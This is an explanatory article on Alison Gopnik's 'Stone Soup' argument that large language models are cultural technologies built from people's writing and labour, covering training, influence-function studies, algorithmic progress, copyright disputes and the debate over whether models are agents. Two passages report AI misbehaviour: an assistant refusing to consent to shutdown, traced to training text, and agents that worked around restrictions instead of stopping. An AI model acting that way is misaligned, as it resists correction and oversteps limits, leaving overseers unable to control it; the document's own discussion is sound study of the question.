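# Alison Gopnik's "Stone Soup" account of large language models

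## The folk tale, the models and where Gopnik makes the argument

The "Stone Soup" account of artificial intelligence is an argument by Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist and philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, about where the abilities of large language models come from. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a statistical model that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer usefully. Gopnik argues that these models owe their abilities to the writing, labour and know-how of a great many people, and that it is a mistake to see them as minds created by an algorithm. She makes the point by retelling a European folk tale. Since at least 2022 she had been arguing that language models belong with writing, print and libraries, which she calls cultural technologies, and she uses the tale to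 make that earlier claim vivid.

### The tale

A hungry traveller comes to a village with an empty pot, and nobody will spare any food. The traveller fills the pot at a stream, drops in a large stone and sets it over a fire. A villager asks what is cooking. The traveller answers that it is stone soup, which is delicious but would be better with a little garnish. The villager gives a few carrots, and others bring onions, cabbage, meat, milk and salt, until the pot holds a real soup. Then the traveller takes out the stone and everybody eats.

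The story varies across Europe. In Scandinavia a tramp boils a nail. In Russia a soldier makes porridge from an axe and carries the axe off, promising to eat it on the road. In Hungary the soldier sells his stone to the old woman he has just fooled. Tellers also disagree about the moral. Some treat the story as a swindle, in which a clever stranger gets a free dinner by pretending that the stone makes the soup. Others, especially in children's books, treat it as a lesson in cooperation, in which people who thought they had nothing to spare each give a little and end up with a meal none of them could have made alone. The plot supports both readings, since the traveller lies and the soup is good. Gopnik wants both readings, and in an interview with the neuroscientist David Eagleman (2025), in *What if AI is not actually intelligent?*, she described her version as a debunking story that is also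 a positive one.

### How developers make a large language model

The claims Gopnik is debunking concern models built on language modelling. In *Language Models*, a guide for newcomers, Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) define this as automated prediction of the next word in a sequence, and note that the idea is decades old. The scale has since changed, as has the range of what models can do by predicting words well.

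The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Developers give the model the beginning of a passage that somebody wrote, and the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (The units are actually "tokens", which are often pieces of words.) The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word the writer used. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for reducing such penalties, calculates which way to adjust each of the model's billions of adjustable numbers so that the loss falls slightly. Developers repeat this process an enormous number of times with more text. Nearly all current models use a network design called the transformer, in which each prediction can draw on all the earlier words in the passage.

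A model learns about clocks, chess and French because this helps it predict what people wrote, though nothing in the procedure is specific to those subjects. Eagleman says the training text is more than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may follow a question with four more questions, as an exam paper would, instead of answering it. Developers usually address this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the ones that people rated well. In a common version, the model writes several answers to one request, raters mark which they prefer, and developers fit a second model to those preferences. The second model can then score answers no rater has seen, which extends the raters' influence well beyond the examples they judged.

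Since about 2024, leading developers have also relied on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model's attempts are scored by an automatic check, such as a proof checker or a software test, rather than by a person. Gopnik's tale has no ingredient that corresponds to this stage. In the Eagleman interview in May 2025, she described learning from the outcomes of one's actions, the method behind the champion chess and Go programs, as a really different approach from language models. Developers were already using that method to train language models by then.

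In the last stage, a user types a prompt, the model produces probabilities for the next word, and the software picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely word. The numbers inside the model do not change during use, so a user who dislikes the answer has to reword the request. Finding wordings that work has become a craft called prompt engineering.

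### What Gopnik means by a cultural technology

For some forty years, Gopnik has studied how very young children learn so much about the world from so little evidence. Her best-known answer, which psychologists call the "theory theory", is that children do roughly what scientists do. They build intuitive theories of physics, living things and other people's minds, which they use to predict things they have never seen. They also look for evidence, and Gopnik considers what parents call "getting into everything" a kind of experiment. Her interest in AI began long before ChatGPT, and she has spent two decades working with computer scientists on machines that might learn the way children do.

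This history gave her an unusual standard of comparison. *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence*, a column she wrote for the Association for Psychological Science in late 2022, compares a four-year-old with GPT-3, then one of the most impressive language models. The boy, puzzled by the clock high on Berkeley's bell tower, decided that somebody had put it up there so that children couldn't reach it and break it. When asked about the clock, GPT-3 replied that it was there to tell the time. A single anecdote about an early model is weak evidence of anything, and GPT-3's answer is correct, but the comparison shows that she is looking for answers that nobody supplied and that still make sense.

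Gopnik uses "cultural technology" to mean a technology that changes how people get information from other people. Examples include writing, print, libraries and internet search engines, and she is willing to count language itself. The term rests on a view of human success that she takes from Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and other scholars of cultural evolution. They hold that the great human advantage lies less in individual cleverness than in the ability to build on what earlier generations found out. Each new cultural technology strengthens that ability. Writing, as she told Eagleman, let people learn not only from their own grandmothers but also from grandmothers who lived far away or long ago.

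Gopnik's favourite illustration is the question of whether she or the Berkeley library knows more. The library holds far more knowledge than she could ever keep in her head, but only she is the sort of thing that can know, and she comes to know things partly by consulting the library. She thinks a language model is like the library in this respect. People find this harder to accept of a model because it replies in sentences, but she points out that the confusion is old. Socrates worried that readers would treat a written text as though it contained a person, one they could not question.

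She does not use the label to belittle. Print and writing, she says, made the modern world, for better or worse.

The definition depends on what a thing does between people, not on how it works inside. It therefore applies easily to a language model, which plainly does pass on what people have written. But a grandmother also passes on what she has learnt, and she is clearly an agent. So the fact that something transmits other people's knowledge cannot by itself show that it has no mind. Gopnik needs further reasons for that half of the claim, and she looks for them mostly in what children can do and models, by her account, cannot.

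### From the library to the soup pot

The claim reached a wide public in July 2022, in Gopnik's *Wall Street Journal* essay "What AI Still Doesn't Know How to Do". The essay discussed GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, four months before ChatGPT was released. The technologist Irving Wladawsky-Berger quotes it at length on his blog, including its central passage. Gopnik thought people should stop asking whether such models were really smart or only good at double-talk: "Intelligence and agency are the wrong categories for understanding them." The essay already includes the library comparison and most of the list of cultural technologies that she has used ever since.

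A few months later, Gopnik made a similar argument in her column for the Association for Psychological Science, without mentioning stone soup. She wrote that AI models "crowd-source" knowledge and do not create it, and that GPT-3 is in effect imitating millions of human writers. She therefore had the idea of pooling about two years before she used the folk tale to explain it. In the column, she described training as predicting the next few words and did not mention paid raters, who are important in the later tale.

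In 2023 Gopnik put the claim in a form that experiments could address. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), which first appeared in May of that year, argued that AI models are cultural technologies and asked what children can do that the models "cannot (yet)". The contrast in the title became her standard one. Imitation means learning what others already know, and innovation means finding out something that nobody has told you. Cultural progress needs both, and she credits the models only with imitation, partly because GPT-3 failed a test in which four-year-olds worked out an unfamiliar machine. The *AI Papers* list on her website dates the journal version, whose title also includes "transmission versus truth", to October 2023.

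That July, Gopnik presented the argument to people who build language systems, in a keynote to the Association for Computational Linguistics in Toronto. The abstract of the keynote, *Large Language Models as Cultural Technologies* (2023), repeats whole sentences of the newspaper essay almost word for word, but adds a research programme. She proposed that researchers give models the problems that psychologists give to children and compare the responses. This may show them which abilities can come from language alone and which require exploring the physical world. The proposal is good partly because the results could count against her view. Each time a model trained only on text solves one of the children's problems, there are fewer abilities that she can say require exploration.

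Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had recently warned about the speed of AI progress, gave the first keynote at the same meeting. Amii's *ACL 2023* (2023), a conference report from a Canadian AI institute, says the two talks offered very different views of ChatGPT's promise. Jackie Brown, in *Rethinking AI*, covers a Berkeley talk that September in which Gopnik again drew on her paper with Yiu and Kosoy. Serrano and colleagues list several rival images from the same year, including the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's "blurry JPEG" of the web and a comparison with markets and bureaucracies by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, both of whom later wrote with Gopnik.

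Gopnik refers to the folk tale in the title of *The Golem vs. Stone Soup* (2024), an invited talk at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. She uses the golem of Jewish legend, a clay figure that comes to life and runs out of control, to represent the picture of AI that she rejects.

Gopnik's argument already compared language models to libraries. That comparison helps explain what kind of thing a model is, but it does little to explain how the model became so capable or who deserves the credit, because nobody credits a library's shelves with what is in the books. Gopnik thinks people do make this mistake with language models, crediting the algorithm with what the contributors supplied. Stone Soup is a story about that error, and one of its characters profits from it.

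Gopnik's essay "Stone Soup AI" was in circulation by 28 February 2025, when the programmer Simon Willison (2025) posted a passage from it on his blog. In the essay, she restated the 2022 claim and added pictures and Wikipedia to the list. Wikipedia suits the tale better than anything on the original list because a crowd of unpaid people built it together. Two weeks after Willison's post, *Science* published an article in which Gopnik, Farrell, Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans extended the claim to "social" technologies such as markets.

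She told the tale at length on Eagleman's podcast, *Inner Cosmos*, on 19 May 2025. She gave the old version first, then a modern one in which technology companies are the visitors and computer users are the villagers. That October she again discussed AI as a cultural technology, this time with the economist Tyler Cowen (2025), in *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*.

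By March 2026 Gopnik had told the story in Los Angeles, to scientists, filmmakers and writers beside a producer's swimming pool. The John Templeton Foundation, which supported the event, says in its report that some of the guests were responsible for the science fiction that shapes how people imagine AI, so she was arguing against the picture of AI as a golem to some of the people who write such stories. When someone asked what would change her mind, she described a system that could explore the external world by itself and revise what it thought because of what it found. She said that would be closer to the intelligence of a two-year-old.

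In July 2026 the story appeared in *The Humanist Review*, a magazine published by Microsoft, although the visitors with the stones in Gopnik's version are tech executives. Gopnik's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026) adds a third story, about a digital child, to the golem and the soup. She had already written about a similar idea in her 2022 column, which quoted Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that instead of writing a program to simulate an adult's mind, one might try to simulate a child's. The 2023 paper had "(yet)" in its title and the 2026 piece does not, though editors often choose titles and the change may not be hers.

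## What goes into the soup: text, paid labour and prompts

When Gopnik told the folk tale to Eagleman, she ended it with the villagers sitting down to eat, amazed that such a soup came from stones. In her modern version, some "tech guys" visit a village of computer users and say they will make artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. Their stones are gradient descent, transformers and a few algorithms. The visitors say it would be better with more data, and the users happily agree to put their texts and pictures on the internet for training. The system improves, but many of its answers are still stupid, so the visitors ask people to mark which answers are good. Gopnik says this part is "literally true" and that whole villages in Kenya do such rating for very small amounts of money, though she gives no figures. Some answers are still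 stupid, so the users learn to think hard about how they word their questions, which is prompt engineering. Then the visitors announce that they have made artificial general intelligence from a few algorithms, and the users admire the brilliant people who invented it.

Both morals of the folk tale apply to language models. Users credit the algorithm with something made from their own writing and judgement, but by pooling what they had, they made something bigger than any one of them could have made alone. Gopnik also warns that if people put in racism or misinformation, it will turn up in the answers.

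Prompts fit the tale less well than the other ingredients. Text and ratings change the model itself, while a prompt changes one answer, like salt that a diner adds to one bowl. A prompt affects a later model only if the company keeps the conversation and trains that model on it. In a Hacker News discussion of Gopnik's essay, a reader called hansonkd complained that companies promise some customers they will not do this. Another reader replied that they had found the opposite in all the terms of service they had read.

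Gopnik's premise is that the abilities of large language models come mainly from what people contributed, and only in small part from the algorithm. Nobody disputes that the contributions are necessary, since an untrained transformer produces gibberish. But the claim that they account for most of the models' abilities needs evidence.

### Tracing answers back to documents

If the premise is right, it should be possible to find the contributors. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, a commentary on the *Science* article he wrote with Gopnik, Shalizi (2025) describes a language model as connecting its user with authors. Someone who asks for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with the people who wrote hundreds or thousands of earlier letters. Shalizi adds that researchers with access to the model and its training data can use influence functions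 to measure this connection.

The direct way to learn what a document contributed would be to remove it, train the model again and compare the two. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

influence of document z on answer f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here L(z) is the model's loss on the document, and its gradient, ∇L(z), gives the direction in which training on that document pushes the model's adjustable numbers. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set changes as those numbers change, so its inverse reduces the push in directions that would sharply increase the loss on the other documents. f is the logarithm of the probability of the answer, and ∇f describes how f changes as the numbers change. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the document in the training set would make the answer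 about 2.7 times as likely.

H is far too big to calculate for a large model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found an approximation that worked on models with up to 52 billion adjustable numbers, and for most of their experiments they scanned at least 10 million passages of training text. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage scored above 1 for any of the eight answers whose scores they plotted. Influences that small can explain a whole answer only if a great many of them add up. But in their model with 22 billion adjustable numbers, the most influential 1 per cent of passages supplied between 12 and 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the question.

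They also looked for direct copying from the training text. Apart from famous passages such as the Gettysburg Address, they found no clear case of an answer copying a whole sentence or following a paragraph's train of thought. To check that the method could detect copying, they gave the model six well-known quotations to complete. The top-scoring passages always contained the quotation.

One answer they traced was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In the smallest model, with 810 million parameters, the top passages merely shared words with the answer, such as a news report about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". In the largest model, the top passage was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010* in which the ship's computer, Hal, talks with the crew as they prepare to leave it behind. The training text therefore seems to include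 the picture of AI that Gopnik wants to replace with Stone Soup.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether models use their training text in the same way when they work something out as when they recall a fact. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 easy mathematical ones (two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line, simple equations) to each of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Then they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer. For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents 55 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. For the mathematical questions, it appeared there twice for the smaller model and never for the larger, although many of the intermediate results appeared lower in the ranking.

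The influential documents for the mathematical questions showed how to solve that kind of problem. For all 20 slope questions put to the larger model, the top 100 documents included some that gave the method as a formula or as computer code. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, which was mostly not true of factual questions. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their 5 million documents are only a sample, and that the model may have relied on rare documents outside it. They think this is unlikely for arithmetic as simple as subtracting 4 from 7.

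These results support Gopnik's main point, since both what the models recalled and the methods they used came from things people had written. They fit less well with her description of a model as a summary of what people have already said. The model took the method for finding a slope from people, but applied it to numbers for which no influential document gave the result. The results don't settle whether this can lead to anything new.

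In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on small models where they could know the right answer. They trained one model on a full set of text and another on the same text after removing, for example, every sentence that contained a particular grammatical construction. If only the first model learned the construction, the removed sentences must have taught it, and an influence function should give them high scores. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the construction. The general finding that influence is widely spread therefore seems safer than any claim about the influence of a single document.

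The influence scores in these studies measure what happens when the text changes and the algorithm stays the same. However accurate they become, they can only divide credit among the villagers who supplied the text, not between the villagers and the stones, which stand for the algorithm.

### Raters, experts and other models

The rating work in Gopnik's tale needs no special training. By 2025, developers were also paying professionals to write worked examples and grade answers in their own fields. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice tasks for models, such as navigating a website or making a financial model in Excel. In June 2026, Patel argued in *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026) that models have perhaps not become much better at learning from few examples, and that developers have mostly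 broadened and improved the training data. If so, the people Gopnik casts as villagers are contributing more than ever.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives the experts less credit. According to *Rethinking the Data Moat*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, he thinks the practice tasks improved mostly because the laboratories learned what to build. The newsletter's author had been closer to Patel's view, but says Greenblatt's arguments made him hesitate.

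Models now do some of the rating too. In a method called constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a model judges answers against them. Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models have produced. Gopnik touched on this when she told Eagleman that DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its cheap models, seemed to have taken advantage of training that others had already done.

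This does not necessarily remove people from the process. Shalizi considers paid raters who secretly have a chatbot do their rating, and says the result is "just a chain and not a loop". The chatbot learned its judgement from earlier text and earlier raters, so the ratings still depend on people. This argument seems right for a model that imitates human judgement, but it is weaker where an automatic check scores the answers. A proof checker, for example, does not depend on anybody's opinion of the proof.

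### Do the stones do nothing?

The soup in the folk tale would be just as good without the stone, but the algorithm is necessary, as readers of Gopnik's essay noticed. In the thread where hansonkd complained about broken promises, dosinga pointed out that a cook can leave out the stones but cannot do without the model. Another reader suggested that the model is the pot rather than the stone.

How much the algorithm adds is something researchers have tried to measure. They often start from a scaling law, an equation fitted to many training runs that predicts a model's loss L from its size and the amount of text:

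L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. The other letters are constants. More text shrinks only the last term, so a small model eventually stops improving however much text is added. A huge model trained on little text is limited in the same way. Because each input is useless without the other, it is hard to say what share of the result is due to the text, just as it is hard to say what share of a field's area is due to its length. Researchers can instead ask how much a better algorithm improves the result from the same resources.

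Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a version of this equation to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, that is a roughly 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They also found that growth in computing power contributed even more to progress than better algorithms did.

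Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested which inventions were responsible for that progress by training small models with and without them. Most made little difference. The large gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it, with the transformer. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, and the gap kept widening with scale. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated the total gain from better algorithms at about 3,360 times, with the switch to the transformer alone worth about 352 times. Their largest transformers had only 29 million adjustable numbers, so this is a long extrapolation and the exact figures could easily be wrong.

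Shalizi partly defends the stones in the story. He suspects that neural networks may be just "the first things tried that worked", and he would like to see other ways of learning patterns in text given equal resources. His favourite candidate is a giant version of Lempel-Ziv, a family of file-compression methods from the 1970s. If that worked nearly as well, the choice of stone would hardly matter. The LSTM result counts somewhat against him, because a rival method got a comparable trial and fell further behind as computing increased. But the LSTM is also a neural network, and Gundlach and colleagues admit that researchers have spent far less effort on tuning large LSTMs. Shalizi thinks his alternatives might well do worse, but that the way they failed would be instructive.

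Some of what researchers count as algorithmic progress may also come from the training data, the ingredients in Gopnik's soup. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of it could be improvement in the data, which would make the name misleading. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares advances in model design since 2019 with advances in training text over roughly the same years, and finds larger gains from the text. Even so, it calls it a "naive interpretation" to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. Better data also comes from engineering, not just from people contributing more text. In 2019 an open collection of training text might hold about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Newer collections draw on the whole web, and their makers train a separate program to predict which pages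 will improve a model.

The premise holds up well as a claim about content, because what a language model knows about clocks or French, and many of its methods for solving problems, came from people who wrote them down. It is much weaker as an explanation of why models improved so fast, since faster hardware, larger budgets and the transformer account for much of that improvement. The companies paid for the computing, but the transformer, one of the stones in Gopnik's story, came partly from the villagers. Researchers at Google published it openly in 2017, building on decades of other people's published research.

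### Did the villagers give?

The villagers in Gopnik's story agree to everything. Les Orchard (2025) likes the story but says in a short blog post, *Involuntary Stone Soup AI*, that this part is wrong. He grants that the travellers brought the cauldron, the stones and the firewood, but says they took the onions and chickens from the villagers' stores and now sell the soup back to them, while complaining that there would be no soup if they had to ask first. The history supports his objection. People had put most of the text online, for reasons of their own, years before anyone asked to train a chatbot on it, and Shalizi notes that the training text also includes novels that somebody pirated and somebody else downloaded onto company machines.

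The obvious reply is that copying an essay doesn't take it away from its author, whereas a carrot put in the soup is gone. A reader called jpadkins made this point to hansonkd, and was told that an employer could use the same argument to justify withholding wages, since the worker had handed over no physical property. A third reader imagined the cook opening a stall in the town square and hurting the business of everyone else who sold food there. This seems to me the stronger complaint, because authors who still have their text may lose their customers.

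Gopnik does not claim that the bargain was fair. She told Eagleman that every cultural technology sets creators against distributors. Writers and publishers need each other, yet each does better when the other is paid less. Local newspapers once eased this conflict by using classified advertisements and weather reports to pay for investigative journalism and arts criticism, but the internet ended that arrangement. Copyright settled the conflict for print, but it mainly protects an author's actual words, and a chatbot can explain what Gopnik thinks about children's learning without repeating a sentence of hers. Eagleman objected that human authors also absorb thousands of lectures and other people's ideas and remix them. She answered that nobody would want to read their books if they only summarized earlier work. By 2026, according to the John Templeton Foundation, she was arguing that creators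 whose work trains AI systems should share in the profits.

American courts have not required that in general. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reviews the main cases. In June 2025 two judges in California found that AI companies had made fair use of the works they trained on, though one of them said that such copying will often be illegal. Anthropic separately agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. The settlement addresses Orchard's complaint about the raided larder, but it doesn't set a price for training on books the company had bought.

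In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a fair use claim by ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on case summaries from its competitor Westlaw. The judges distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the ruling does not decide whether a company may train a chatbot on unlicensed text. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending that November.

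Eagleman mentioned one proposal for sharing the money, a "digital dividend" that would pay an author a few pennies whenever their work had supplied, say, a tenth of a per cent of an answer. Influence functions are the natural tool for calculating that share. Sindlinger and colleagues list compensation among the proposed uses of such methods, but their own tests suggest that the scores are still too unreliable for paying individual authors. The amount of computing required is also a problem, since Ruis and colleagues estimate that ranking all of a model's training text for a single question takes about as much computing as training the model did.

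## Whether a cultural technology can be an agent

Gopnik also argues that if a language model's abilities come from what people wrote and judged, then nobody has created a new mind, and calling the model an intelligent agent is a mistake. She offers Stone Soup to replace another old story, which she thinks shapes how most people imagine AI.

### The golem story

In the Jewish legend of the golem, the rabbi of Prague makes a figure out of clay and brings it to life by magic. The golem defends the community for a while and then goes mad. Gopnik told Eagleman that people were telling stories like this long before the Industrial Revolution, and that such stories never end well. The John Templeton Foundation quotes her on the modern version, in which the golem is a super-intelligent agent, "a smarter nerd than the smart nerds in Silicon Valley", and so it takes over the world.

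She thinks this story is factually wrong, because current models combine other people's thoughts and do not go out and learn for themselves. She also thinks people who expect a golem will prepare for the wrong problems.

In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (2025), Gopnik's collaborator Henry Farrell, a political scientist, suggests why the story is so persuasive. He borrows the explanation from the anthropologist Scott Atran, who argues that evolution gave people a very sensitive mechanism for detecting agents, such as predators and prey. It makes them see faces in clouds and angry gods behind lightning. Until recently almost every sentence anyone heard came from a person, so a chatbot sets the mechanism off very easily. Eagleman gives the example of someone who hears a noise at night, goes looking for an intruder, and finds that it was the wind. This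 explains why people would take a chatbot for an agent even if it were not one, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, because the mechanism sometimes detects a real agent.

### The category mistake

Gopnik argues, roughly, that a large model summarises what people have already said, and that a store of what people have said, such as the Berkeley library, is not the sort of thing that can know anything, however much it holds. She concludes that the same is true of a language model, and that anyone who treats it as an intelligent agent is making what philosophers call a category mistake. Gilbert Ryle, who made that term famous in 1949, gave the example of a visitor who sees all the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks where the university is.

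In the *Science* article *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) maintain that scaling, the practice of building larger models with more data and computing, will not turn large models into agents. They are confident of this because they think that treating a model as an agent is a category mistake, an error about what kind of thing it is. Scaling would not correct that error, just as adding books to a library would not bring the library closer to knowing anything.

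The same article complicates the first step. When asked, a model can turn a plain argument into flowery metaphors or ornate prose into plain language, which no library catalogue does. Farrell and colleagues therefore say that models do more than summarise, and compare them with markets, bureaucracies and elections. A market price compresses what many producers and buyers know and want into one number, so a buyer need not understand how the goods were made. Elections similarly compress opinions, and bureaucracies sort people into categories. All of them lose information. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building.

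The comparison with markets helps Gopnik's case, because a market price reflects more than any one trader knows, yet few people think a market has a mind. But markets and bureaucracies are full of people who want things, which makes the comparison less helpful to her. Some philosophers also hold that a well-organised company really is an agent, with aims that its members need not share.

Farrell and colleagues write that intelligent agents can perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence accumulates, and design new goals. They grant that an artificial system could do all this one day, since human brains do, but describe existing attempts, such as those in robotics, as very far from it. If a machine could become an agent by acquiring these abilities, people have to check whether a particular system has them, and the answer for a chatbot in 2022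 may not hold for a different system in 2026.

Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024) make a stronger version of the argument, without this concession, in *LLMs don't know anything*. They compare a model to a map, which knows no routes, and to an abacus, which has no talent for sums. Maps and abacuses are tools that people use for purposes the tools themselves do not have. They ask the reader to imagine coloured lights appearing on a wall in a repeating sequence of green, yellow, red. Anyone can learn to predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside is making the pattern, or what would change it. They think people get the idea of making something happen from their own and others' goal-directed actions, and that no amount of prediction can supply it.

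This is a good argument about a system that only observes. Goddu and colleagues contrast prediction with what they call instrumental knowledge, which animals and people gain by noticing the effects of their actions. But developers now train models on the results of the models' own attempts, which looks much more like how animals and people gain instrumental knowledge. Goddu and colleagues also argue that models perform our tasks and not their own, but the same is true of sheepdogs, which are agents.

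### Sampling from a distribution

Shalizi, a statistician, puts the case in technical terms. A language model, Shalizi writes, is a probability model of sequences of symbols, and a prompt selects part of the distribution:

P(continuation | prompt) = P(prompt followed by continuation) / P(prompt)

The probability a language model gives to a continuation of a prompt is the share of all text beginning with that prompt that continues that way. Hardly any prompt appears word for word in the training text, so the model has to treat similar passages as the same, which statisticians call smoothing. If a user tells the model to "be an agent", it samples the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. Shalizi says this is not the same as being an agent, just as a novelist who writes a murderer's diary has not killed anyone.

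He also denies that models have goals even in the sense that a thermostat has one. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heating to close the gap. In a footnote, he admits that part of him wants to find a goal in a language model. If the model ran for long enough, the prompt would gradually stop affecting its output and it would settle into sampling from its long-run distribution. One could call that its goal, though he says this is not what people have in mind.

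Another footnote is more important for the argument. Shalizi notes that developers can deliberately train a model towards a distribution that differs from the one in the training text, and that human feedback does this to some extent. In the standard idealised treatment, the best such model is

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(r(y)/β)

Here y is an answer, r(y) is its score, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. Suppose y is a computer program, and r(y) is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if it fails any. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a passing program over a failing one by about 148.

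The software still samples from a probability distribution over text, but the distribution now gives more probability to text that succeeds, including text that was rare in the original collection. One could also write down a probability distribution over a chess player's next move, and this would not show that the player isn't trying to win. Shalizi's description is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the behaviour is directed at a goal.

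### What the origin of an ability shows

The Stone Soup account is about where a system's abilities come from, and Gopnik draws a conclusion from it about what the system is. Two Go programs from Google DeepMind show the problem with this inference. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, learned entirely by playing against itself, without human games.

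AlphaGo drew heavily on human games, while AlphaGo Zero depended much less on human contributions. Yet both programs look ahead, choose moves that make winning more likely and respond to what the opponent does. There is no obvious reason to call one an agent and not the other, and anyone who denies that either is an agent needs a reason unrelated to human games. Gopnik gave one when she told Eagleman that such programs only try to get a high score, while children want to find out how the world works. Her reason concerns what the programs aim at, and it applies equally to both.

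A story that Shalizi tells supports a similar point about roles. In January 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written a program to prove theorems in logic, but their computer was on back order, so they ran the program on people. Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students each took a card and acted as one subroutine or one part of the memory, and together they proved the theorems. Shalizi uses the story to show how alike a social organisation and an information-processing system can be. But Simon's eleven-year-old was both a component of such a system and an agent. A language model's role in passing on culture likewise does not rule out its being an agent.

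The origin of an ability does affect what it is evidence of, however. A fluent letter used to be good evidence that somebody had meant what it said. A model trained to predict the text of letters would write the same letter whether or not it wanted anything, so its fluency and its remarks about its own wishes are very weak evidence that it wants something. For example, Grosse and colleagues traced the AI assistant's refusal to be shut down partly to a scene with Hal. Gopnik is right that people who infer a mind from a conversation are relying on bad evidence, and better evidence would have to come from what a system does.

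### Models that act

The hard case for Gopnik is a model that developers run in a loop with tools. A program gives the model a task, such as fixing a software bug, and the model writes a command. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The model may read a file, change a line, run the tests and, if one fails, try something else. This can go on for hundreds of steps. Developers also train models on such tasks and reward the attempts that succeed.

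METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon doubled every four months on METR's original chart, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

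The figures depend on the method of analysis. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation tried, but that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Everyday work is also messier than a test. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), horizons extrapolated from METR's chart at an 80 per cent success rate are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

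Long horizons matter to whether a system is an agent because things go wrong during a long software task, and a system that could not notice this and change course would rarely finish. A long horizon alone is not enough, since a pocket calculator, which is not an agent, can finish in a second what would take a clerk all day.

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compared Romeo with iron filings near a magnet. If a card is in the way, the filings press against it and stay there. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way round. His goal stays fixed while his path changes, which James took to be a mark of a mind. On this view, we can judge agency by goal-directed behaviour without settling whether the system is conscious or where it learned that behaviour.

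A coding agent does well by this standard. When one approach fails, it tries another, and an observer can often predict what it will do by asking what would make the tests pass. It also has the parts that Shalizi found missing when he compared a language model with a thermostat. The test result serves as the temperature reading, passing the tests as the thermostat's setting, and the agent's next edit as the switch. In October 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had taken actions nobody intended. In most of Anthropic's cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

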